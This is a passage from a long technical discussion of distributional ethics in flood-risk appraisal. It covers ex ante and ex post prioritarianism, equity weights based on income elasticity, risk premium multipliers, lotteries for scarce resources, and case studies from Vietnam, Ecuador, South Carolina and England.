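A prioritarian who judges ex post rejects the bold plan even though it gives both farmers better prospects. The law professors Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico defend judging ex post. In a phrase that Mongin and Pivato quote, policymakers should attend to "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

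The case for overruling the farmers is strongest if exactly one of them will win, for example because rain will fall in only one of their two valleys. The operator then knows that the bold plan will leave one farmer at 64 and the other at 16. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that the farmers' agreement carries little weight here, because one of them would object if they knew who was going to lose.

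Judging ex ante can lead a planner to choose a plan they are certain to regret. The bold plan's results of 64 and 16 score 12 in total, while two results of 38 score 12.33, yet a planner who judges ex ante picks the bold plan. In a larger example from Fleurbaey, climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and in both scenarios the final distribution is much worse than it would be without climate change. If everyone's expected well-being stays the same, a planner who judges ex ante has to call the change harmless.

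If the farmers instead share one valley and win or lose together, neither result is unequal and both farmers want the bold plan. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could then justify refusing it. A prioritarian can answer that priority for the badly off doesn't depend on inequality. But a planner who refuses the plan for that reason treats the farmers as more averse to risk than they are, as in Anandi's choice of treatment.

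### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey looks for a rule that avoids both results. It uses the equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

e(u) = g⁻¹[(g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)) / n]

If g is the square root, the planner averages the square roots of everyone's well-being and then squares the result. For levels of 64 and 16, the average of 8 and 4 is 6, so the equivalent is 36. The average level is 40, and the difference of 4 is the cost of the inequality. To score a plan, the planner works out the equivalent for each possible result and then averages these figures, weighted by their probabilities. The cautious plan scores 38. The score of the bold plan depends on how the farmers' luck is related:

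| The farmers' luck | Possible results | Score of the bold plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| They win or lose together | Both at 64, or both at 16 | 40 | Bold |
| Independent | Both at 64 (¼), both at 16 (¼), one of each (½) | 38 | Tie |
| Exactly one wins | One at 64, one at 16 | 36 | Cautious |

Fleurbaey proves that a planner essentially has to use such an average if three conditions hold. First, the planner never prefers a plan that turns out worse than the alternative in every possible case. Second, when people are certain to end up equally well off, the planner ranks plans by their expected well-being. Third, when there is no risk, whatever is better for everyone is better overall. The utilitarian rule, in which g is a straight line, also meets these conditions, so they don't require the planner to care about inequality.

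Unlike a prioritarian sum, the rule is not separable. Suppose the plan affects only the first farmer's water, and the second farmer's well-being is fixed. With the square root, the bold plan scores higher if the second farmer's well-being is below about 37, and the cautious plan does if it is above, even though the first farmer's prospects are the same in both cases.

The people who most clearly face no further risk are the dead. Fleurbaey points out that leaving them out, though seemingly sensible, makes the evaluation depend on when the planner makes it. Including them means that the well-being of past generations affects what risks the living may take. Fleurbaey finds this less odd than it sounds, because for some versions of the rule it matters only if bad luck could leave later generations worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. No refinement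 removes the difficulty. Fleurbaey also proves that a planner who respects the wishes of any group that shares a risk while everyone else's well-being is fixed, and who never prefers a plan that is worse in every possible result, must use a weighted sum of expected well-being, which rules out aversion to inequality.

Tossing Diamond's coin also scores no higher than choosing a family directly (both score 36), unless well-being already includes the value of a fair chance, as Broome suggests. Fleurbaey assumes that it does and leaves the details to later work.

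### Floods that strike a whole district

A flood usually damages a whole district at once, while house fires and burst pipes strike scattered homes. Suppose a district has 1,000 households, each with a well-being of 64, and a disaster lowers a household's level to 16 for the year. One hazard is a flood, which has a 1 in 100 chance each year of hitting every household. Another hazard hits exactly ten households every year, chosen at random. Each household faces the same 1 in 100 risk under either hazard, so the utilitarian rule and both kinds of prioritarian sum treat the two as equally bad.

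The two prioritarians still disagree about how much well-being to give up to remove either hazard. The one who judges ex ante would accept a guaranteed loss of 0.48 units per household, which is the expected loss. The one who judges ex post would accept about 0.64. Mongin and Pivato report Adler and Sanchirico's similar observation that judging ex post typically leads to devoting more resources to risks such as pandemics and natural disasters, which threaten everybody slightly and hurt a few people very badly.

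Fleurbaey's rule does distinguish between the hazards, but the size of the difference depends on who is included in the calculation. The table shows the drop in the average equivalent, multiplied by the number of households. Everyone outside the district stays at 64.

| Households in the calculation | Ten homes every year | Whole district, 1 year in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the district alone) | 638 | 480 |
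| 2,000 | 639 | 560 |
| 1,000,000 | 640 | 640 |

A planner who considers only the district would judge the flood less bad because it makes nobody worse off than their neighbours. This advantage disappears at the national level, since a flood in one district leaves its residents far behind the rest of the country. Whether households suffer losses together therefore matters most when a hazard threatens most of the population being considered, such as a drought across a whole river basin. An agency that adopts the rule has to specify the population, because a local office and a national one could rank the same hazards differently.

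The rule treats one great catastrophe as less bad than the same number of scattered losses, but many people have the opposite intuition. Fleurbaey compares three hazards that each kill one of two people on average. The rule gives the highest priority to preventing the hazard that is certain to kill exactly one person, then to independent risks, and the lowest to the hazard that kills both or neither. Fleurbaey attributes the opposite intuition to a fear that a catastrophe would endanger later generations, whose interests the calculation should already include. Floods give people more immediate reasons for this intuition, because when a whole district is under water, neighbours can't take each other in and builders are hard to find. These effects increase each household's loss, so an agency should include them in its damage estimates. If the agency uses the same loss per home for a burst pipe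 and a regional flood, the rule will understate the harm from the flood.

### Drawing lots

Schools and medical schools have used lotteries to allocate places, and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. Saunders describes the considerable public outcry when Brighton and Hove, in England, began to allocate school places by lot. Defenders argue that equal chances are a substitute for satisfying equal claims, and that a lottery, unlike an auction, excludes unjust influences. An American judge made a similar point about a seaman called Holmes, who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to guard against "partiality and oppression".

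Broome's theory implies that a lottery is only second best. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that Broome takes fairness to mean treating equal claims equally, and that giving the good to nobody does this perfectly. A lottery gives people equal chances but then treats them unequally. An agency allocating a home should hold a lottery only because the benefit of housing someone outweighs the remaining unfairness.

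If claims are unequal but close, Broome recommends a lottery in which stronger claims have better chances. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) turns this into a procedure. The program draws one person at a time, and each person's chance is their claim divided by the total claims of everyone not yet drawn. For one place and claims of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the chances are 50, 44 and 6 per cent. A ranking would give the place to the first person every time. If the claims measure benefit, the lottery's expected benefit is about a tenth lower than the ranking's.

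Some philosophers object that nobody can calculate the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that every allocation method has this problem, and that a fixed ranking hides it. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant, so the choice of model determines that person's result. This argument supports a lottery only among people whose claims the data can't distinguish. It is a poor reason to give someone with a reliably weak claim a 6 per cent chance of a home that another family badly needs.

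The same reasoning can apply to flood schemes. With logarithmic utility, the weighted benefits in districts B and C are $550,000 and $600,000 a year. If the likely error in these estimates is larger than the difference between them, an even draw between the districts is defensible. If the estimates are right, the draw would lower the expected weighted benefit by $25,000 a year compared with choosing C. But residents live with the result for decades, and there may not be another draw.

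### Repeated bad luck

A single fair draw may do little for someone who is turned down everywhere. Jain and colleagues measure the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. Suppose five housing offices have the same applicants, and each has places for a quarter of them. If all five use the same ranking, 75 per cent of the applicants get nothing, compared with about 24 per cent if each office holds its own draw with equal chances. The draws have to be independent, because five offices that shared one list of random numbers would again serve the same people.

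Even then, nearly a quarter of the applicants lose five times. An agency could guarantee a place after a certain number of losses, but a concern for equal chances does not justify this, because the losers had their chances. An example from Epstein and Segal shows that the best division can depend on whether we judge chances or outcomes. Two people share two units of money, and a coin toss decides which of them gets good health. For each person, good health adds 10 to utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3 in total. Society's score is the product of their expected utilities. Dividing the money equally regardless of the toss gives each person an expected utility of 7, while giving it all to the loser gives each 6.5, so equal division is the better plan. After the toss, however, the product of their actual utilities is 24 if they divide the money equally and 30 if the loser gets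 it all. Epstein and Segal think society should keep to the original plan.

An agency that considered only fair chances would refuse extra help to a flooded household because it once had the same chance of staying dry as everyone else. That policy is consistent, but few agencies would defend it in public. A designer who wants to limit repeated losses is judging outcomes, so the program has to score each person's record over several rounds.

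### What a program has to know

To judge ex ante, a program needs each person's expected well-being under each option. It also needs a record of earlier chances to avoid repeating a lottery it has already held. Calculating an ex post prioritarian sum requires the range of possible results for each person. Applying Fleurbaey's rule requires knowing what happens to everybody in the same event, so separate damage estimates for each district are not enough. The agency has to simulate whole storms or droughts, score the distribution that each one produces, and average the scores.

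Designers may choose between fair chances and fair outcomes for convenience, without discussing the choice. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) evaluates expected utilities (ex ante) rather than realized ones, and gives two reasons. In any one round, everyone who misses out has a utility of zero, which makes several common welfare functions useless, and over many rounds people's average utilities approach their expected ones. The long-run argument is reasonable for weekly clinic appointments but fails for permanent homes and flood walls, which most people get once or never.

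What an algorithm can guarantee also depends on whether it averages over possible outcomes before or after finding the largest cost. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) distinguishes between siting a facility to minimise the largest expected cost to anyone and siting it to minimise the expected value of the largest cost. Suppose a planner tosses a coin to put a flood shelter at one end or the other of a ten-kilometre road, with one household at each end. Each household expects to travel five kilometres, but one of them always has to travel ten. The coin toss is therefore as good as building in the middle under the first aim, but twice as bad under the second. The ex-ante and ex-post aims do not always conflict. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) identifies situations in which a division that is envy-free ex ante also has the best chance of being envy-free ex post.

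The gap is largest when an agency has to answer requests as they arrive. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies a program that divides a fixed budget among n people in sequence and can't take anything back. It compares the program with a planner who knows every request in advance, scoring both with a version of the Atkinson formula. If the probabilities of the requests are known and the score is calculated ex ante, the program can always reach at least half of the planner's score, however much priority it gives to the worse off. If the score is calculated ex post and the priority parameter is above 1, the best guarantee is 1/n of the planner's score, or 1 per cent for 100 people, which the program could get by giving everyone an equal share. The program has to hold back resources in case someone worse off arrives later, but there is no way to know how much to keep.

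With a parameter below 1, an ex post guarantee of about 19 per cent is possible for any number of people. All of these figures are for the least favourable pattern of requests, so real performance may be much better. An agency that wants to give strong priority to the worst results can also avoid part of the problem by collecting requests for a month and deciding them together.

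## Calculating an equity weight from income, damage and risk data

To use any of these rules on money, an agency has to estimate how much an extra dollar is worth to each person. Most economists do this with a short formula. It needs two incomes and one disputed number, the elasticity η, which is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when income rises by 1 per cent. The whole calculation has seven steps:

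1. Identify who bears each loss now, and so who would gain from preventing it.
2. Estimate the yearly consumption of each of these people or households. Income after tax is the usual substitute, adjusted for the number of people who live on it.
3. Choose a reference income, at which the weight is 1. Many analysts use the national median.
4. Choose η.
5. Calculate each weight as (reference income / own income)^η.
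6. Multiply each household's gains and losses by its weight, including its share of the costs. Leave out items that already have the same value for everyone.
7. Report the weighted and unweighted totals side by side.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that a person with yearly consumption c has the following well-being:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln c if η = 1

The slope of this function is c^−η, which is the marginal utility of a dollar. Dividing it by the marginal utility at the reference income r gives the equity weight:

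w = c^−η / r^−η = (r / c)^η

This function has the same form as the Atkinson formula, which converts well-being into moral importance, but it converts money into well-being. It assumes that η is the same at every income. Doubling income from $15,000 to $30,000 a year therefore reduces the value of an extra dollar by the same proportion as doubling it from $60,000 to $120,000.

With district B's $60,000 as the reference income and an η of 1.4, the weight is 2^1.4, or about 2.64, in C and 0.38 in A. The choice of reference income doesn't affect the order of the three schemes, but it can change whether a scheme passes a benefit-cost test if the agency weights the benefits and not the costs. Suppose C's scheme costs taxpayers $500,000 a year and each taxpayer consumes $60,000. With $60,000 as the reference, the weighted benefits are $792,000 and the scheme passes. With $30,000 as the reference,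 C's weight is 1, the benefits are $300,000 and the scheme fails. If the agency weights the costs too, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.58 with either reference.

C's scheme prevents $300,000 of damage a year whatever its weight. The $792,000 is a weighted total, not money that anyone will save, so an agency that publishes only that figure will mislead people about what it is buying.

### Who gains, and which items to weight

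Suppose that landlords who live in A own 600 of the 1,000 homes in C, and that two thirds of the damage is to buildings and one third to their contents. The landlords bear the damage to their buildings, so their share of the benefit should have A's weight of 0.38. C's weighted total then falls from $792,000 to about $520,000, less than B's $550,000. An analyst who credits the landlords' savings to their tenants would wrongly choose the scheme for C.

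Landlords can also gain later through higher rents. The UK Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) covers this kind of pass-through as well as the weights.

Another mistake is to weight a value that is already an average, such as the single value of a statistical life. The weights are meant to correct amounts that depend on what people own or can pay, and averaging has already removed part of that dependence. With the weights above, a death in C would count about seven times as much as a death in A. Similarly, if the agency valued avoided property damage at the three-district average of $583 per household and then applied the weights, C's total would be $1.54 million, almost twice the correct figure.

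### Estimating η from behaviour

Most estimates of η come from data on saving. If people's marginal utility falls quickly, they want steady consumption and will not postpone much of it to earn more interest. Economists therefore measure how consumption growth responds to interest rates. If growth rises by 0.6 percentage points when the real interest rate rises by one point, η is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The method assumes that people can borrow and save freely, which many poor households can't.

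Insurance provides similar evidence, because people whose marginal utility falls quickly will buy cover even when premiums are well above expected claims. Hammitt considers it a logical error to infer marginal utility from either kind of behaviour, for much the same reason that Sen and Weymark gave against Harsanyi. Bernoulli's hypothesis would answer the objection for insurance, but it is only an assumption.

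Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people's incomes with how satisfied they say they are in happiness surveys. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used this method in 2008 to estimate η at 1.3. It works only if each step on the satisfaction scale represents the same change in well-being and a score of 7 means the same for everyone.

Tax schedules give an estimate if the legislature wants everyone to sacrifice the same amount of well-being. If T is the tax on income y, then u(y) − u(y − T) has to be the same at every income, which implies

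η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone with an average tax rate of 20 per cent and a marginal rate of 30 per cent, η is 1.6. But legislators also consider work incentives and interest groups when they set tax rates. Hammitt adds that if they already give priority to the worse off, the rates reflect that priority as well as marginal utility, so an agency that used the result as η and then applied a prioritarian factor would count the priority twice.

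Another method gives a much lower η. It assumes that the same small improvement in the chance of survival adds equally to everyone's well-being, so if richer people will pay more for it, a dollar must matter less to them. In pooled studies, willingness to pay for safety rises by about 0.6 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent, which makes η about 0.6. A would win at that value, so the choice of method affects the result.

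Acland and Greenberg's 2023 meta-analysis of American and British research combined 1,711 estimates from 158 studies. They left out the evidence on safety because they think the underlying model is too simple to describe how people feel about the risk of death. The average η was 1.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.05). It was 1.7 for studies of saving and 1.2 for studies of what people buy. Older studies averaged 1.9, and those since 2000 averaged 1.1. None of these differences was statistically significant once they controlled for the others.

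The confidence interval makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Of the estimates based on saving, which are the great majority, 14 per cent are negative and 26 per cent are above 5. Averaging removes much of the random error, but it doesn't establish that saving behaviour measures well-being. Hammitt concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement. That seems right, although the evidence still makes some choices more reasonable than others, and an η of zero, for instance, would be hard to defend.

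### Asking the public

Researchers can also ask people directly how much weight the worse off should get. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. With a move from 2 to 3 valued at 100, the median answer for a move from 9 to 10 was 49. The full set of answers fitted an inequality aversion of 0.48.

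This number corresponds to γ in the Atkinson formula, not to η, and a prioritarian agency would use it in addition to η. The effect is small for whole districts. If life satisfaction averages 7 in B and 6.5 in C, the extra factor for C is (7/6.5)^0.48, or 1.04, which raises a weight of 2.64 to 2.73. For an individual with a life satisfaction of 3, the factor is 1.5.

Many respondents found the task hard, and about a fifth said the questions made no sense to them at all. The answers from that fifth implied an aversion slightly below zero, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. The method also affects the answers. Layard and Oparina compare their results with another recent British study, which asked 300 adults to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. In that study, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth only 2 to 13 per cent as much as moving someone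 from 2 to 4, while in Layard and Oparina's study it was worth more than half as much.

Surveys about income have the same problem. According to Layard and Oparina, people who judge transfers from a richer person to a poorer one usually show an inequality aversion of 0.1 to 0.5, while people who choose between two societies, one richer on average and the other more equal, show 1 to over 3. An agency that used these figures as η would select A based on the answers about transfers and C based on the answers about societies. An agency that commissions its own survey should therefore ask both kinds of question and publish both results.

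Other surveys estimate weights without assuming a formula. *Who Should Get Money?* (2024) finds that Americans give more weight to the poor than US taxes and transfers imply. An agency that infers its weights from the tax system may thus do less for poor people than the public wants. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti asked 569 people in the UK to divide resources that determine the health of hypothetical individuals. They used the participants' beliefs about who is responsible for low income or smoking to estimate weights for health. A weight that depends only on income can't reflect such beliefs.

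Some published estimates of inequality aversion don't belong in the formula. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) reports averages of 0.467 and 0.331 from 40 articles. These figures come from a model of how much people mind having less or more than someone else, so they are not estimates of η, even though they would be plausible values for it.

### Official values and the three districts

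In February 2026, the British Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reported that it was 40 per cent shorter than the previous edition. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition more strongly encourages using distributional weights where they are relevant.

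HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes an η of 1.0, though it also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Discounting needs η because future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. However, the Treasury based the equity weights in the 2018 edition of the Green Book on the estimate of 1.3, which comes from happiness surveys. So a person twice as rich as the reference has a weight of 0.5 if they live in the future and 0.41 if they live today. This difference is hard to justify if both values of η measure how quickly marginal utility falls.

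*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, re-examines the evidence on η and includes a chapter on welfare weights. The Treasury may change its approach in response, but it can also reject the recommendations. In the United States, federal guidance from 2023 suggested an η of 1.4, but Hammitt notes that the government revoked it in 2025 and restored 2003 guidance that does not endorse weights.

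The table shows what different values of η mean for the three districts, with B's income as the reference.

| η | Weighted total in A | Weighted total in B | Weighted total in C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900,000 | $550,000 | $300,000 | A |
| 0.5 | $636,000 | $550,000 | $424,000 | A |
| 0.8 | $517,000 | $550,000 | $522,000 | B |
| 1.0 | $450,000 | $550,000 | $600,000 | C |
| 1.4 | $341,000 | $550,000 | $792,000 | C |
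| 1.61 | $295,000 | $550,000 | $916,000 | C |
| 2.0 | $225,000 | $550,000 | $1,200,000 | C |

A and B tie when 2^η equals 900/550, at an η of about 0.71, and B and C tie when 2^η equals 550/300, at about 0.87. A therefore ranks first below 0.71, B between 0.71 and 0.87, and C above 0.87. Because C ranks first at both 1.0 and 1.6, the agency's officials don't have to choose between those values, only decide whether they believe η is above 0.87. Reporting these switching points is more useful than reporting one total with a single value of η, since a reader who disagrees about η can see whether the disagreement affects the choice.

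### The household's own risk

A 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $30,000 has the same expected annual damage as losing $300 every year. The rare large loss is worse for a household without insurance, because its consumption drops sharply in the year of the flood and each dollar it loses then is worth more than a dollar in a normal year.

Kind, Botzen and Aerts (2020), in *Social vulnerability in cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management*, correct for this with a risk premium multiplier. Let P be the yearly probability of a flood and z the share of a year's consumption that it would take. The household would pay up to m dollars a year to remove the risk, where m makes it indifferent between paying and taking its chances:

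u(c − m) = (1 − P) × u(c) + P × u(c − zc)

Solving this for m and dividing by the expected loss, P × z × c, gives the multiplier:

R = [1 − {1 + P × ((1 − z)^(1−η) − 1)}^(1/(1−η))] / (P × z)

In Kind and colleagues' example, a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 500 would cost a person $500, so the expected loss is $1 a year. For someone who earns $10,000, removing the risk is worth only $1.03 a year if η is 1.2, because the loss is a twentieth of their income. For someone who earns $700, Kind and colleagues give a value of $2.97, but their formula gives $1.99, and $2.97 would need an η of about 1.8. With either value, the poorer person would pay much more than the expected loss.

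Kind and colleagues then multiply the result by the equity weight. The multiplier compares a dollar in a flood year with a dollar in a normal year for the same person, while the equity weight compares a dollar for two people in a normal year. Using both is therefore not double counting, even though both come from falling marginal utility and tend to favour the poor. If a loss is certain, the multiplier is 1, but a poor person's dollar should still get a higher weight. The multiplier still applies to a large uninsured loss when everyone has the same income and all the weights are 1.

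The algebra confirms this. For a small yearly risk, the household's willingness to pay is roughly its expected loss of well-being divided by its marginal utility in a normal year:

m ≈ P × [u(c) − u(c − zc)] / u′(c)

The equity weight is u′(c) / u′(r). The agency multiplies this weight by the household's expected loss of well-being divided by u′(c). The u′(c) terms cancel, leaving the expected loss of well-being divided by u′(r), and u′(r) is the same for every household. The agency therefore counts each household's loss of well-being exactly once.

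The multiplier depends heavily on how households pay for repairs. A flood costs a household 75 per cent of a year's consumption in district A, 92 per cent in B and 100 per cent in C. Savings or loans let a household spread the loss over several years, which lowers z. The table uses an η of 1.4.

| Years over which households spread the loss | Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B | Multiplier in C |
|---|---|---|---|
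| 1 | 2.44 | 4.51 | No usable value |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

If households in C had to bear the whole loss in one year, they would have nothing left to live on. The formula then implies that they would give up their entire income to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a flood, so its result can't be used in an appraisal. If everyone can spread the loss over five years, the weighted totals rise to about $381,000 in A, $632,000 in B and $922,000 in C. The correction increases C's lead, but by much less than the equity weights do. It would matter more if households in A had insurance and those in C had neither insurance nor credit.

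### Insurance and the factor of 30

Kind and colleagues applied both corrections to three wards of Ho Chi Minh City in Vietnam, with an η of 1.2 and a flood that has a yearly chance of 1 in 100. They simulated 10,000 people per ward from data on incomes, house sizes and water depths. They found almost no data on how residents would pay for repairs, so they compared different assumptions. These are their results for the ward with the most damage:

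| How residents pay for the damage | Yearly cost of the flood risk |
|---|---|
| Insurance or public aid covers everything | $328,000 |
| No insurance, aid, savings or credit | $11,213,000 |
| Residents spread losses over five years, and aid stops the flood from pushing anyone below the poverty line | $342,000 |

The cost without any protection is about 34 times the expected annual damage in this ward, and about 30 times across the three wards. More than 99 per cent of the total comes from residents who would lose more than a year's income, so equity weights and risk multipliers explain very little of the difference. About 77 per cent of the affected residents are in this group, and Kind and colleagues valued each such loss as a death, at about $150,000. They say it isn't very realistic to assume all these people would die, because governments and aid organisations would probably step in.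 The factor of 30 is therefore an upper limit for a place with no safety net, and other agencies shouldn't multiply their own damage estimates by it.

With targeted aid, the cost falls almost to the ordinary expected damage. The aid would cover about 36 per cent of the damage in this ward, at an average cost of $121,000 a year. In the other two wards, the corrected cost is lower than the expected damage because incomes there are above the city's average, so the equity weights reduce the total.

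The comparison suggests that an agency should check what insurance and aid residents have before it designs a wall. A scheme that cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is worth about $10.1 million a year in this ward if residents have no financial protection, but $308,000 a year if the government provides targeted aid. Where the government pays for repairs, part of the benefit of a wall goes to taxpayers instead of residents, and the agency should apply the taxpayers' equity weight to that part.

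### Durán, Ecuador

The corrections didn't change the order of the three wards in Ho Chi Minh City. They did change the order of neighbourhoods in Durán, a flood-prone canton near Guayaquil in Ecuador. Frontuto, Dalmazzone and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Aversion, Inequality and Economic Evaluation of Flood Damages*, used survey data on 213 households in 18 census sectors. For floods that come about once in five years, the four sectors with the most expected damage were:

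| Sector | Average household income | Expected annual damage | With equity weights | With equity weights and risk multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4002 | $7,153 | $13,901 | $57,056 | $111,872 |
| 28008 | $5,943 | $12,723 | $50,473 | $76,053 |
| 6011 | $9,324 | $12,433 | $31,884 | $54,220 |
| 18002 | $5,452 | $11,502 | $76,014 | $180,015 |

Sector 18002 moves from fourth place to first. With the risk multipliers alone, sector 4002 stays first until the equity weights are added.

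For tenants, Frontuto and colleagues counted only damage to the contents of the home, up to $145 per square metre, compared with $436 for owners. They found that many poor households would lose more than a year's income, which makes z greater than 1, where the formula doesn't work. So they divided the loss by income plus the value of everything a flood could destroy. If a family earns $5,000, owns a house worth $20,000 and loses $6,000, z falls from 1.2 to 0.24. This keeps the formula working, but it treats the house's value as money the family could spend. A family without access to credit can't use that value to buy food, so the method probably understates the harm to poor owners.

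The paper is also inconsistent about η, which is 1.5 where it calculates the weights and 1.2 where it presents the results. Frontuto and colleagues report that expected damages hardly changed when they varied η from 1.1 to 1.9. The small sample is a bigger concern, because the survey covered only 10 to 13 families per sector. In sector 18002, the average damage after both corrections was $15,001 per household while the median was $1,944, so one or two very poor families may have determined which sector came first.

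### Area averages and very low incomes

For sector 18002, the equity weight at the average income is 1.785. Applying it to the sector's total damage would give about $20,500, not $76,014. The figures differ because the weight rises faster and faster as income falls, so an area's poor households raise the average weight by more than its rich households lower it.

Using average income can understate the weighted total in an area with unequal incomes. Suppose half the households in District C consume $15,000 a year and half consume $45,000, so the average is $30,000. With an η of 1.4, their weights are 6.96 and 1.50. If every household avoids $300 of damage, C's weighted total is $1,269,000, compared with $792,000 using the average income. But if damage is proportional to consumption, so that poorer households avoid $150 and richer ones $450, the total is only $859,000. The agency therefore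 needs to know how damage varies with income inside each area, as well as how many poor people live there.

Taruna's (2024) master's thesis, *Exploring equity weighting at the household level for flood risk assessment*, tested household-level weights in Charleston County, South Carolina. The census reports how many households in each small area fall into each income bracket, but not who lives in which house, so Taruna assigned incomes by assuming that richer households live in more valuable buildings. In 150 of 259 areas, the median household weight was between 1.1 and 2 times the weight based on average income. In a test where every home lost 10 per cent of its value, weighted damage across most of central Charleston was two to four times as high with household weights as with area-average weights, though in one area it was lower.

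The incomes that Taruna assigned to individual buildings are much less reliable than the spread of incomes in an area. When Taruna varied the estimated building values at random, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the weights of individual households changed a great deal. An agency with similar data could use the income brackets to calculate a better weight for each area, but it shouldn't use the incomes guessed for individual buildings to decide which house to protect first.

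Household data create another problem, because a very low recorded income produces a very large weight. The lowest income in Taruna's simulated population was $1,107 a year. With a reference income of $60,000 and an η of 1.4, that household would have a weight of about 268, so $1,000 of damage to its home would outweigh $100,000 of damage to a home in C. Few people in a rich country live on so little. A very low income in the data often belongs to a student, a retired person living on savings or a business owner after a bad year, and consumption would be a better guide to their standard of living.

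Acland and Greenberg limit weights to between 0.5 and 5 in their applied work, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency has also capped its multiplier. England's environment department avoided the problem in 2004 by using a fixed factor for each broad social group. A cap protects the ranking from bad data, but it also removes real differences. With a maximum of 5 and an η of 1.4, everyone below about $19,000 a year has the same weight, including families who really live on $5,000. The lower limit would raise A's weight from 0.38 to 0.5 and its total from $341,000 to $450,000. C would still rank first, but an agency that sets limits should also run the ranking without them and check the income data of any household that changes the result.

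## Flood appraisal in England and the Netherlands

England's environment department, Defra, has changed the distributional part of its flood appraisal several times since 2004. It introduced weights by social class, then higher payment rates for poor areas, and now reserves a minimum share of the budget for those areas. The Netherlands gives everyone behind its main flood defences the same legal minimum of safety, whatever their income.

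### Weights by social class

English analysts estimate the cost of flood damage to homes with curves that relate it to water depth. Some of these curves vary with the occupants' social class, because richer households own more. In *Flood and Coastal Defence Project Appraisal Guidance*, Defra (2004) warned that a scheme for a community of managers and professionals could therefore displace one for a poorer community upstream. In a supplementary note that July, Defra gave analysts a factor for each class. AB covers managers and professionals, C1 junior office staff and supervisors, C2 skilled manual workers, and DE other manual workers and people living on state benefits.

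Defra started from the Treasury's weights for each fifth of the income distribution. It then averaged them for each class, using a 2001 election survey to find how many people in the class belonged to each fifth. This is the calculation for DE:

| Income group | Treasury weight | Share of class DE | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.25 | 37.5% | 0.844 |
| Second fifth | 1.45 | 43.6% | 0.632 |
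| Middle fifth | 1.05 | 11.8% | 0.124 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.75 | 3.4% | 0.026 |
| Highest fifth | 0.45 | 3.7% | 0.017 |
| Total | | 100% | 1.64 |

The factors for AB, C1 and C2 are 0.74, 1.12 and 1.22. Damage of £20,000 therefore counts as £14,800 for an AB household and £32,800 for a DE household. The note is inconsistent, because its text gives the Treasury weight for the lowest incomes as 2.45, which would raise the DE factor from 1.64 to 1.72.

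Averaging by class removes much of the difference between rich and poor. A pound counts five times as much in the lowest fifth as in the highest, but only 2.2 times as much for DE as for AB. This is enough to change the result for the three districts. Suppose that A, B and C belong to classes AB, C1 and DE, and to the highest, middle and lowest fifths of income:

| Weights | Total in A | Total in B | Total in C | Winner |
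|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors by class | $666,000 | $616,000 | $492,000 | A |
| Treasury weights by income | $405,000 | $578,000 | $675,000 | C |

If B's residents were skilled manual workers instead of office staff, the class factors would give it a total of $671,000, and it would narrowly win. An agency that knows people's incomes should use them directly.

Defra recommended using the factors only where AB or DE households predominated and good data were available at reasonable cost. It thought the factors for C1 and C2 would make a negligible difference. But the five Treasury weights average 1.19, so leaving mixed areas unweighted, in effect giving them a weight of 1, puts them at a disadvantage. Damage in a DE community then counts for 64 per cent more than the same damage in a mixed community, whereas the full set of factors would make the difference 34 to 46 per cent.

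The note is more careful elsewhere. Analysts had to publish weighted and unweighted results together. For rented homes, they had to weight building damage by the owner's class and contents damage by the occupier's. They were not to weight the separate allowance for stress and ill health, around £200 a year per household, because it already accounted for distribution.

At the time, Defra also ranked schemes with a priority score that included an allowance for deprivation. A scheme in a poor area could therefore gain from both the DE factor and the score. Defra told analysts to treat the two as separate for the time being and left the question of double counting to a future review.

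### One value for every home

Between 2005 and 2007, the consultancy Risk Solutions tested a proposal by Professor Sugden to show the costs and benefits of flood schemes separately for each group of people affected. The consultants reworked four appraisals and found that these had treated equity differently, as reported in Defra's *The 'Sugden' Approach*. Analysts had recognised equity as an issue in three of the appraisals, but had adjusted the benefits in only one. In the other two, they had only recorded how deprived the local wards were. Since schemes compete for the same national budget, a community's place in the ranking could depend on which method its analyst chose.

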